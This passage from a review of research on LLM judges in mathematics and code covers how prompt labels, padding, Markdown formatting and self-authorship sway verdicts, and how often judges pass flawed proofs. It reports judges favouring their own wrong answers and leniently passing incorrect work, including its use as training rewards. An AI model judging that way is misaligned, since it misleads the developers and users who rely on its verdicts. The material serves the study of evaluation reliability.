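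| Refined revision | 76.7 | 65.5 | 86.9 | 16.8 |
| Follows an expert handbook | 71.7 | 71.7 | 78.1 | 23.9 |
| Gives step-by-step reasoning | 74.4 | 69.8 | 73.8 | 31.7 |
| In a style 90% of developers preferred | 61.3 | 76.0 | 58.3 | 47.2 |
| Extended and highly detailed | 57.6 | 80.2 | 30.4 | 72.1 |

Without labels in the prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer 58% of the time. When the prompt described that answer as confident in tone, the model chose it about 92% of the time, whether or not it was correct. When the prompt called it extended and detailed, the share fell to 29%. The "verbosity" label made both judges less likely to choose the answer it was meant to favor. They may have penalized the answer described as long, or they may have favored the other because "to-the-point" sounds like praise. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because each label describes both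 answers.

The labels swayed Qwen2.5-Coder-3B easily because it could barely judge the answers without them. Its accuracy without labels, averaged over the two orders, was 53%, barely better than guessing. Qwen3-4B was 71% accurate, and the labels affected it much less. The labels also mattered more on difficult problems. In code repair, when the correct answer came second, calling the first a refined revision lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by about 2 points on easy pairs and 18 on hard ones. Answer order also matters most when a judge cannot tell which answer is right.

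Some of the labels would be useful information if they were true. A refined revision is described in full as having been edited for clarity and correctness, which gives a judge that cannot decide between two programs some reason to prefer it. Such a judge is wrong only if it relies on the label when the code shows that the label is misleading. Another label, which named the judge's own model family as the author, had small, mixed effects.

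Zhao and colleagues also ran every comparison twice at a temperature of 0.6. Without labels, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict both times on 59% of the code generation pairs and 50% of the test generation pairs. With the label about a confident tone, these figures rose to 86% and 81%. The model became more consistent because it was following the label, so a developer who checked only repeat consistency would have thought it had become a better judge. Qwen3-4B was more consistent without labels, at 84% and 71%.

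Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 44% of the prompts, compared with 99% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. In many of the other cases, it kept writing until it ran out of space, or it started solving the programming problem and never chose an answer. Zhao and colleagues leave these cases out of the accuracy figures, so the figures for Qwen3-4B cover less than half of the benchmark, probably the easier part. The set of answered pairs may also differ from one label to the next. Differences of a few points between Qwen3-4B's rows are therefore weak evidence.

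Their results for a third judge, which they call only GPT, are unusable. In code generation, GPT's overall accuracy is exactly 12.48 percentage points above Qwen3-4B's in all twelve conditions. The gap is always 8.50 points in code repair and 19.03 in test generation. Two different models could not produce this pattern in independent measurements. Whatever the cause, the figures cannot show how labels affect GPT's judgments, and they are a reason to treat the rest of the study with caution until somebody repeats it.

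### Padding an answer is different from completing it

A proper test for verbosity bias has to change an answer's length without changing its quality. This is difficult because added material can also improve the answer. Adding a paragraph on the history of the calendar to the faulty leap-year function would only make the answer longer, but adding the missing rule for century years would also make it better. So if a judge prefers longer answers in an ordinary set of responses, it may be rewarding padding, or it may be correctly choosing more complete answers.

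Soumik (2026) tested padding and completeness separately in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, a different paper from Shi and colleagues' study of answer order, which has the same main title. The padding test has 50 pairs, each with a short answer and a rewritten version meant to add words but no new facts. The completeness test has 25 pairs, each with a full answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. Using both tests distinguishes judges that would look alike on either one alone. In the table, the padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The first three rows show imaginary judges.

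| Judge | Padding score | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | +1.00 | 100% |
| Always picks the shorter answer | −1.00 | 0% |
| Considers only the content | 0 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro looks perfect on the completeness test, but it also rewards padding. The padding test alone cannot show whether Claude Sonnet 4 penalises all long answers or only those with filler.

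Soumik concludes that three judges favour length and that Claude favours brevity. The evidence is good for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, and a judge picking at random would show a gap at least that large about half the time. Claude's preference also depended on the prompt. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step, Claude's score rose to +0.06 and GPT-4o's to +0.26. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reduce verbosity bias here, and it seems to have created some in GPT-4o.

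In 16 of Soumik's 50 pairs, the answer that was meant to be padded turned out shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by their actual length, which is fair to the judges, but they do not test padding as intended. The questions include ten in mathematics and ten in coding, but Soumik does not report the length results for either subject separately.

For a task with right and wrong answers, the more important question is whether length can make a judge choose the wrong one. Soumik's padding test cannot show this, because the two answers in a pair are meant to be equally good. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems, but they used reward models, which are trained to output a score and do not follow a judging prompt. They compared an incorrect solution with a correct one of similar length, about 180 words, and then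 with the correct one padded to about 480 words.

An older reward model could not tell the correct solution from the incorrect one when they were similar in length, but it usually preferred the correct solution when that solution was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and more often chose the short wrong solution over the padded correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they selected training data to remove the preference for length. Prompted judges may behave differently, but the result shows that a length bias can reverse between generations of models, even in mathematics, so a fixed penalty for long answers could make a judge worse.

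Fein and colleagues also changed the tone of the answers themselves, whereas Zhao and colleagues only described it in a label. When a correct answer began with an admission that its author was not entirely sure, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The test sets cover general knowledge as well as mathematics, so the effect on mathematics alone could differ.

### Grammar, slang and formatting

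The strongest evidence that style matters less in logical subjects comes from a study of simulated student work. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer once with grammar mistakes, once in informal language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B graded the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 10, with explicit instructions to ignore grammar and style.

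The judges did not follow this instruction when grading essays. Informal language lowered scores by an average of 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen, non-native phrasing by 1.35 and 0.90, and grammar mistakes by 0.60 and 0.30. In mathematics and programming, the average change was only about 0.1 points for either judge. One of the twelve comparisons in these two subjects was statistically significant, a 0.40-point penalty from Qwen for non-native phrasing in mathematics, but one such result in twelve could easily be a coincidence.

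This is the reverse of what He and colleagues' claim about logic-intensive domains would predict, but the evidence from mathematics is weaker than it looks. The judges gave nearly every mathematics answer close to full marks, so the correlation between their marks and the human marks was about zero (0.00 for Llama and −0.04 for Qwen). A judge that gives everything a 10 can neither penalise slang nor reward good work. The programming result is more convincing, since the correlation there was about 0.48.

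The essay results may also overstate the bias. Jadhav and colleagues gave each question one human mark and did not have people mark the rewritten versions separately. Slang doesn't change the meaning of "Subtract 5 from both sides", but it may make an argumentative essay less clear or less persuasive. They started from good answers in every subject, so they could not test whether polished writing helps a wrong solution to pass.

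Moon and colleagues found large effects on code and Jadhav and colleagues found almost none, probably because they changed different things. Jadhav and colleagues varied grammar and slang, which carry no information about whether a solution works. Moon and colleagues used comments such as "correct code" or a description of what a program does, which bear on whether the code works even when they are false, so a judge that relies on them is trusting bad evidence. Difficulty may also play a part, because Jadhav and colleagues used simple exercises such as solving 2x + 5 = 13, where a judge hardly needs any other clue.

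Formatting is an exception to the pattern. Soumik also gave the judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a simple way to add headings, bullet points and bold text. Scores are averaged over both orders of the answers and range from +1 if the judge always preferred Markdown to −1 if it always preferred prose.

| Judge | Mathematics and reasoning | Coding | Factual questions | Following instructions | Creative writing |
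|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |

Every judge favoured Markdown more in mathematics and coding than in creative writing. The preference was just as strong for factual questions, so the exception is creative writing rather than the logical subjects. Each figure is based on only ten questions.

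Part of the preference may be reasonable, since a calculation is often easier to follow as a list of steps than as a paragraph. To check this, Soumik had two people choose between the versions in 30 of the pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time, whereas every judge except GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. There were only two people, and one was Soumik, but the gap is wide for most of these judges.

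As in the padding test, the two versions have the same content, so choosing the Markdown one is not a logical error. But a preference for Markdown could still decide a comparison between two models that solve the same problems and format their answers differently. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same format before judging them, which takes little work and does not require knowing which format a particular judge favors.

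## Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge sometimes has to grade its own answers, as when a benchmark uses one of the ranked models as the judge, or a coding tool uses a model to compare its own program with another model's. Self-preference means that the judge chooses its own answer over another model's. The prompt usually doesn't identify which model wrote each answer, so only the text can lead the judge to favour its own, for instance because an answer contains phrasing or mistakes that the judge would produce. When Zhao and colleagues added a false label naming the judge's own model family as the author, the effects were small and mixed.

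### Why choosing oneself proves little

A model is right to pick its own answers when they are better than its rivals', so simply counting how often models pick their own answers would make every strong model look biased. Comparing scores has the same problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Surface* (2025) that a judge may score its own answers higher because of bias, because they are better, or both.

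Chen, Wei and colleagues, a different group, separated the two causes in pairs with exactly one correct answer. They call a self-choice legitimate if the judge's own answer is the correct one and harmful if it is the wrong one. They measure the two differently:

legitimate share = self-choices in which its own answer is right / all self-choices

harmful rate = self-choices in which its own answer is wrong / all pairs in which its own answer is wrong

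The table applies these measures to three invented judges, each with 100 such pairs.

| Invented judge | Own answer right | Chooses itself | Legitimate share | Harmful rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the right answer | 90 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Strong solver that always picks itself | 90 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Weak solver that always picks itself | 30 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 30% |

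The second judge never reads the other answer, yet when it chooses its own, the choice is legitimate 90% of the time. A high legitimate share is therefore weak evidence that a judge is fair. The harmful rate is more informative because it covers only pairs where the judge should choose the other answer.

### Better solvers make better judges

Chen and colleagues tested 11 judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The problems were 500 mathematics questions (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, and the short Python tasks in MBPP+, which come with unit tests. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders and each time replied with a single letter that stood for one of the answers or a tie.

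The models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges. The correlation between solving accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.90 in code and 0.71 on the knowledge questions. Qwen2.5-72B judged 92% of the mathematics pairs correctly, while Llama-3.2-3B judged 52% correctly.

Part of this correlation comes from the design, because one of the two answers is always the judge's own. In the table of invented judges, the two that always pick their own answer ignore the other one, yet the better solver is still the more accurate judge. The design doesn't explain all of the correlation, because Tan and colleagues also found that judging accuracy was close to solving accuracy, and their judges mostly compared answers written by another model.

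Stronger models also chose their own answers more often. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 55% of all mathematics comparisons. When only one answer in a pair was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right 97% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better. This fits the outcomes, but it does not show that the judge recognised the better answer each time.

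### When the judge's own answer is wrong

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where it was wrong and its opponent was right. This harmful rate was the highest of the 11 judges, while Llama-3.1-8B's was only 30%. Chen and colleagues warn that stronger models may be more biased towards themselves when they are wrong.

The 86% figure needs care because it is an average that counts all seven opponents equally, however many pairs each supplied. The rate was 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Some opponents supplied very few pairs. Against Mistral-7B, for example, Qwen2.5-72B had a harmful rate of 100% but an overall accuracy of 98.8%, so it was wrong and Mistral-7B right on at most six of the 500 problems.

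The result against Phi-3.5 may not be based on any cases. One of Chen and colleagues' tables gives a harmful rate of 100% for this pairing, while another gives a legitimate share of 100%, which would mean that Qwen2.5-72B never chose its own wrong answer over a right one from Phi-3.5. Both figures can be correct only if there were no pairs in which Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and Phi-3.5 was right, in which case the harmful rate is meaningless. Without Phi-3.5 the average falls to 84%, so the general finding still holds.

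The trend across model sizes is also hard to interpret. Because Chen and colleagues count contradictory verdicts as a tie, a judge that always picks the first answer has a harmful rate of zero. A weak judge whose verdicts depend on the order of the answers can therefore look fair.

The rate of harmful self-preference, averaged over the 11 judges, was lower in mathematics (53%) and code (51%) than on the knowledge questions (58%).

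### Replacing the judge's answer with another model's

A judge that cannot solve a problem may fail to recognise the right answer, no matter who wrote the wrong one. A high harmful rate would then show only that the problem is difficult for the judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (January 2026) by removing the judge's own answer from the pair.

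They start with a problem that the judge got wrong and an opponent got right, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. They then replace that answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same problem and leave the opponent's right answer in place. The judge now has nothing of its own to prefer. For each problem x, the difference is:

Δs(x) = s(x, own wrong answer, right answer) − s(x, another model's wrong answer, right answer)

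Here s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers listed, averaged over both orders of the answers in the prompt. If several other models got the problem wrong, Roytburg and colleagues average over those models. The excess is the mean of Δs over all the problems, and it measures the part of the preference that depends on the judge having written the answer.

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, which was 20.0 percentage points more than it gave wrong answers substituted from another model. The substitutes therefore received about 34.1%, so nearly two thirds of the apparent self-preference remained when the wrong answer came from another model. The 20-point difference is statistically significant but based on only 20 items, and the reported p-value implies a margin of roughly 10 points either way.

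The next table breaks this result down by opponent. The third column is the second minus the excess. Phi-3.5 has no row because Roytburg and colleagues report no result for that pairing.

| Opponent with the right answer | Vote for the judge's own wrong answer | Vote for another model's wrong answer | Excess, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.6% | 94.7% | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.5% | 57.7% | 38.8 |
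| Gemma-2-2B | 71.9% | 58.8% | 13.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.5% | 44.6% | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 17.6% | 23.0 |
| Mistral-Small | 21.2% | 4.4% | 16.8 |

The individual rows are unreliable because they cover so few items, but the first one illustrates the argument. Qwen2.5-72B almost always preferred its own wrong answer to Mistral-7B's right one, but it preferred other models' wrong answers nearly as often, so a preference for its own answers explains very little of this result. Mistral-7B's correct solutions may have been badly written.

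Chen and colleagues' figure of 86% is a share of verdicts, while Roytburg and colleagues' 54.1% is an average probability. A judge that always put 60% of its probability on its own answer would choose itself every time, giving a harmful rate of 100% but an average probability of 60%. Chen and colleagues also give each opponent equal weight. Averaging the second column of the table in this way would give 65% instead of 54.1%. The drop from 86% to 54.1% therefore doesn't measure how much bias the substitution removed. The correct comparison is between 54.1% and 34.1%.

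### How much self-preference is left

Roytburg and colleagues applied the substitution to all 11 judges and all three of Chen and colleagues' benchmarks. The table shows their average results for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Average vote for own wrong answer | Average excess, percentage points | Judges with a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 39% | 2.0 | 2 of 11 |
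| Code (MBPP+) | 33% | 4.4 | 7 of 11 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 49% | 6.9 | 7 of 11 |

In mathematics, only Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B had a significant excess. Seven of the other judges were slightly harder on their own wrong answers than on the substitutes. The stronger judges made few mistakes, so small samples may hide some real effects. Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points on 29 items and narrowly missed the threshold for significance. In code, more judges had a significant excess, but none exceeded 10.3 points.

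The average excess was larger on knowledge questions than in mathematics or code. It was 6.6 points for eight judges on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, though the judges were different and other models supplied the labels. So the evidence does not suggest that judges favour their own answers more in logical subjects than in others.

Across all nine datasets, which include news summaries and translation, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the level found with substitutes. In their abstract, Roytburg and colleagues describe the other 89.6% as the part that survived the test, but their conclusion and the results for individual judges fit the 10.4% figure.

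The substitutes are an imperfect control because two wrong answers can be wrong in different ways. Qwen2.5-72B was one of the strongest models in the study, so its mistakes may have been subtler or better presented than those in the substitutes. That would produce an excess even without self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes with the same wrong final answer, and then only those from the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. Averaged over the three benchmarks, Qwen2.5-72B's excess was about 8 points in both checks, compared with 13 with all the substitutes. Leaving out models from the judge's own family made little difference to the overall results.

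A wrong verdict does the same harm to the person relying on it whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. If the judge favours its own writing, any other competent judge should help. If the problem is too hard for the judge, another judge that can't solve it either may make the same mistake.

### Does reasoning first reduce self-preference?

Chen and colleagues repeated their test with a short chain of thought before the verdict, and then with reasoning models made by training the same or similar base models on DeepSeek-R1 outputs. The table gives the harmful rate averaged over five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, not including Qwen2.5-72B.

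| Benchmark | Verdict only | Short chain of thought | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Code | 52% | 32% | 11% |
| Knowledge | 66% | 54% | 49% |

Reasoning helped more in mathematics and code than on the knowledge questions. In mathematics, the short chains averaged about 100 to 240 tokens, and those of the reasoning models about 800 to 1,500. The last column is not strictly comparable, because the reasoning models judged their own answers, which contained a different set of mistakes.

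A lower harmful rate may mean that the judge favours its own answers less, or only that it identifies the correct answer more often. Roytburg and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by repeating the substitution with a short chain of thought. Each cell in the next table gives the excess in percentage points, first without and then with reasoning.

| Judge | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge |
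|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 / −7.3 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 0.3 / −12.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 / 4.4 | 9.0 / 4.1 | 23.3 / 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 / 18.9 | 6.6 / 0.9 | 10.3 / −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 / 18.4 | 6.9 / 2.5 | 12.9 / 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 / 8.3 | 0.5 / 2.3 | 17.1 / 10.3 |

With reasoning, the excess rose in mathematics for three of the five judges, including by 21 points for Qwen2.5-14B. It fell for four judges in code and for all five on the knowledge questions. Roytburg and colleagues call the effect of reasoning inconsistent. In each comparison, the results with and without reasoning also cover different numbers of items. Qwen2.5-14B's mathematics result comes from 28 items without reasoning and 122 with it, so the rise may partly reflect a different selection of problems.

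These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes a judge less likely to choose its own wrong answer. They cast doubt only on the explanation that reasoning does this by reducing self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which had the lowest harmful rates, so it is unclear how much of that improvement is specific to the judge's own answers.

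### Judges that mark their own code

In the studies so far, the judge compared two answers. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues tested pointwise judging, where the judge assesses one answer at a time, in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (July 2025). Eight models wrote Java and Python functions and then judged whether their own and other models' functions were correct. Unit tests supplied the ground truth.

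Only GPT-4-turbo gave significantly better verdicts to its own Java functions than to the other models'. On a scale where 0 is a fail and 1 is a pass, it overrated its own code by an average of 0.41 and each of the other models' code by between 0.19 and 0.35. GPT-3.5-turbo overrated its own code by 0.13, almost exactly as much as it overrated some of the other models' code.

Crupi and colleagues describe GPT-4-turbo's self-preference as negligible because the effect size was below 0.148. With pass/fail verdicts, this effect size is the difference between two pass rates, so a gap of just under 14.8 percentage points would still count as negligible, although it could easily change the ranking of two similar models.

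GPT-4-turbo seems to favour its own code somewhat, at least in Java. If the mistakes in that code were simply harder to spot, other judges should have overrated it too, but none of the other four judges that Crupi and colleagues considered most reliable overrated it more than every other model's code.

GPT-4-turbo was also among the judges that underrated human-written code. All the human-written Java functions had passed their tests, but it rejected 47% of them, compared with 28% of all the Java functions that passed. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model. Problem difficulty may explain part of the gap, because the human solutions cover every problem in the set, while the models' correct solutions cover only the problems they could solve.

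### Newer judges

The tests above use old models. Even the newest judges tested on mathematics and code came out in early 2025. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 mostly newer judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but they used general instructions. Only 3 of the 100 prompts involve code, and there is no mathematics category.

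In one study, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer, and the researchers kept pairs of answers with scores within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. A positive result means the judge favours its own answers.

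Eight of the 20 judges favoured themselves, nine favoured other models, and three were close to neutral. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored +0.23 for self-bias and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.23, though both were good at spotting large differences in quality. Yang and colleagues also asked four strongly self-favouring judges to give an explanation before their verdict, which sometimes raised the bias slightly.

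These scores do not isolate the effect of authorship as well as Roytburg and colleagues' substitution does. A judge that favours long answers and writes longer ones than its rivals will choose its own more often, even if it would rate the same answers just as highly had another model written them. Still, the results show that some recent judges favour their own answers and others are biased against them, to varying degrees, so a correction that lowers every judge's rating of its own answers would make some of them worse.

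*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also prefer answers from their own model family and from models that behave similarly. A judge closely related to the model it grades may therefore be less independent than it appears.

The size of self-preference in current judges on mathematics and code is unknown. The older tests give good reason to expect that it will rarely matter on problems the judge can solve, because the judge's own answer is then correct. The risk is greatest on problems the judge gets wrong, though the main danger there is probably that it cannot recognise the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's poor results on its own JudgeBench pairs fit this, because it had written both answers in each pair and so could not favour itself over another model. Using a judge from an unrelated family is a sensible precaution against both problems, but only if that judge can solve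 the tasks it is judging.

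## Do judges pass too much or reject too much?

A judge that grades one answer at a time can pass wrong answers or fail correct ones. Passing wrong answers is the worse mistake when the verdicts are used as training rewards. When a judge reviewing code fails correct programs, developers try to repair programs that have no faults.

Accuracy counts the two mistakes alike. Take a lenient judge that accepts 96% of correct answers and rejects 25% of incorrect ones, and a harsh judge with these rates reversed:

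| Judge | Accuracy, half of the answers correct | Accuracy, one in ten correct | Accuracy, nine in ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: accepts 96% of correct, rejects 25% of incorrect | 60.5% | 32.1% | 88.9% |
| Harsh: accepts 25% of correct, rejects 96% of incorrect | 60.5% | 88.9% | 32.1% |

When nine answers in ten are wrong, the lenient judge's accuracy is 0.1 × 96 + 0.9 × 25 = 32.1%. Out of 1,000 answers, it passes 96 correct ones and 675 incorrect ones, so only about one in eight of the answers it passes is correct. On a balanced set, the two judges have the same accuracy, although they make opposite mistakes. Some researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, which doesn't depend on the mix of answers. It is 60.5% for both judges, so it also doesn't show whether a judge passes too much or rejects too much.

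The lenient judge's rates come from *Beyond Consensus*, where only about 7.5% of the feedback on students' programs was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the wrong feedback, more than any other judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Its accuracy works out to about 82%. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the wrong feedback would reach about 91%, so choosing by accuracy would rule out the judge that caught the most wrong feedback.

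### Proofs at university level

Some of the highest measured leniency comes from advanced mathematics. In *QEDBENCH* (February 2026), Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues had five models write more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems from ten upper-undergraduate and early-graduate subjects. Forty-eight experts marked the proofs, with two assigned to each problem where possible and a third settling disagreements. They used six marks: 1.0 for a complete proof, 0.9 for one small oversight, 0.75 for one small, isolated error, then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

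Gonzalez and colleagues had seven judge models mark the same proofs under two grading prompts. Each judge received a rubric describing what earns each mark on the problem, but it gave one mark for the whole proof, so the judging was still holistic. Both prompts called the judge a strict academic evaluator and required it to give only the mark, then justify it in a follow-up message. The expert prompt allowed standard graduate theorems, while the course-specific prompt told the judge to penalise advanced theorems that the proof did not derive.

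A mark of 0.9 or more counts as a pass. The two error rates are then:

leniency rate = proofs that the experts failed and the judge passed / all proofs that the experts failed

harshness rate = proofs that the experts passed and the judge failed / all proofs that the experts passed

With the expert prompt, the leniency rate was 74.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, 39.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider their strongest judge. These rates are shares of the proofs that the experts failed. The experts passed 67.7% of all proofs, so Llama's undeserved passes made up about 24% of the total.

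Near misses cannot account for most of the leniency. Passing a proof with an expert mark of 0.75 would be easy to forgive, since it is nearly right but still counts as a fail. However, the average expert mark was 0.795, and the 67.7% of proofs that passed all had marks between 0.9 and 1.0, so the failed proofs must have averaged between 0.37 and 0.58. In the rubric, 0.5 means several small mistakes, or one that affects other parts of the proof.

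Comparing overall pass rates is a poor way to check a judge. Gonzalez and colleagues single out DeepSeek-V3 as the closest to the experts because it passed 72.2% of the proofs, but its harshness rate of 12.3% was the highest of the seven judges. It wrongly passed about 13 of every 100 proofs and wrongly failed about 8, so these errors largely cancelled out in its overall pass rate.

The next table gives the results with the course-specific prompt, in per cent.

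| Judge | Accuracy | Leniency rate | Harshness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.7 | 41.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 81.6 | 34.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.5 | 41.5 | 7.9 |
| Grok 4 | 80.6 | 39.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.9 | 35.1 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 76.9 | 59.5 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.9 | 72.1 | 3.4 |

The worst judge is only seven points less accurate than the best, but its leniency rate is twice as high. A judge that passed everything would be 67.7% accurate, which is not far below Llama's accuracy.

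The stricter instructions lowered leniency by less than five points for the three judges above. They also raised DeepSeek-V3's harshness rate to 16.1%, but some of that harshness may come from following the instructions. The experts marked only by the expert standard, so a judge that followed the extra rule and marked down an answer for using an advanced theorem would appear harsh. The pattern of leniency persisted when the judges were asked for only a pass or fail instead of a mark.

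The direction of the errors also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 higher than the experts' on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's marks were 0.14 lower than the experts', and Grok 4's were 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept unstated steps in a routine contour integral, while the judges deduct marks for them.

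Differences in how well the solvers did probably account for part of this. They did badly in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27.3% of the problems, and nearly perfectly in complex analysis. A judge has a lot of room to mark too high when most proofs deserve a low mark, but can only mark too low when most deserve full marks. A judge that gave every proof 0.9 would therefore look generous in combinatorics and harsh in complex analysis, despite treating them the same way. Combinatorics also seems to contain only 11 problems, since the published pass rates there are multiples of one eleventh.

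### Competition proofs

Agreement between judges and experts looks better on olympiad problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by six models. Thirteen people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, or nearly qualified for it, labelled the proofs correct or incorrect. When two of them graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. On a test set of 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.4% and GPT-4.1 61.4%. Dekoninck and colleagues added GPT-5 after the first release in June 2025.

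They conclude that the best models judge proofs about as well as people do. That is a fair statement about agreement, but only 36% of the test proofs were correct, so a judge that failed every proof would score 64%, better than GPT-4.1. The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether GPT-5 more often passed incorrect proofs or failed correct ones. It passed about 17% of the incorrect proofs if all its mistakes were undeserved passes, or failed about 30% of the correct ones if all were undeserved fails.

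In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (August 2026), Grayzel compared three cheap open-weight judges with two frontier models. The main test used 200 olympiad proofs that experts had marked from 0 to 7, where 6 or 7 is a pass. The judges saw a reference solution but no marking scheme, and could give only marks of 0, 1, 6 or 7. The two error columns below are calculated from Grayzel's summary statistics.

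| Judge | Pass/fail agreement | Wrongly passed, of 143 | Wrongly failed, of 57 | Cost of 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 20 (14%) | 5 (9%) | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 16 (11%) | 12 (21%) | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 25 (17%) | 4 (7%) | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 84.0% | 26 (18%) | 6 (11%) | $28.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 36 (25%) | 5 (9%) | $0.71 |
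| Fail everything | 71.5% | 0 | 57 (100%) | none |

Two of the judges did no worse than the frontier models, at a small fraction of the price. The sample is too small to say more about the top four. GPT-OSS-120B's 87.5% was the best of its four runs, which averaged 85.1%.

Four of the five judges leaned towards leniency. DeepSeek-V4-Flash leaned towards harshness on the same proofs with the same prompt, so the direction depends partly on the model. It also depends on the proofs. On the full set of 1,000 from which Grayzel drew the 200, Gemma passed 28% of the incorrect proofs and failed 5% of the correct ones. On a different benchmark of 435 proofs, it passed about 8% of the incorrect ones and failed 15% of the correct ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was even harsher on that benchmark than on the 200 proofs, failing 39% of the correct ones. Correcting for a judge's bias therefore requires measuring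 it on similar work.

All these leniency rates are well below those in *QEDBENCH*. Grayzel's judges are mostly newer, the problems are easier to grade against a reference solution, and Grayzel ran most of the models at their strongest reasoning setting. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences matters most.

### How a faulty argument gets through

Suppose the problem is to count the leap years from 1901 to 2000. A solution assumes that every fourth year is a leap year, divides 100 by 4 and gets 25. The answer is right because 2000 was a leap year, but the argument is wrong. It would also give 25 for 1801 to 1900, which had only 24 leap years. A judge that solves the problem itself will also get 25, so it may not check the argument.

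Models often reach the right final answer through invalid reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues had people check the reasoning behind correct final answers to recent competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had found the right answer about equally often, but requiring a valid argument as well lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

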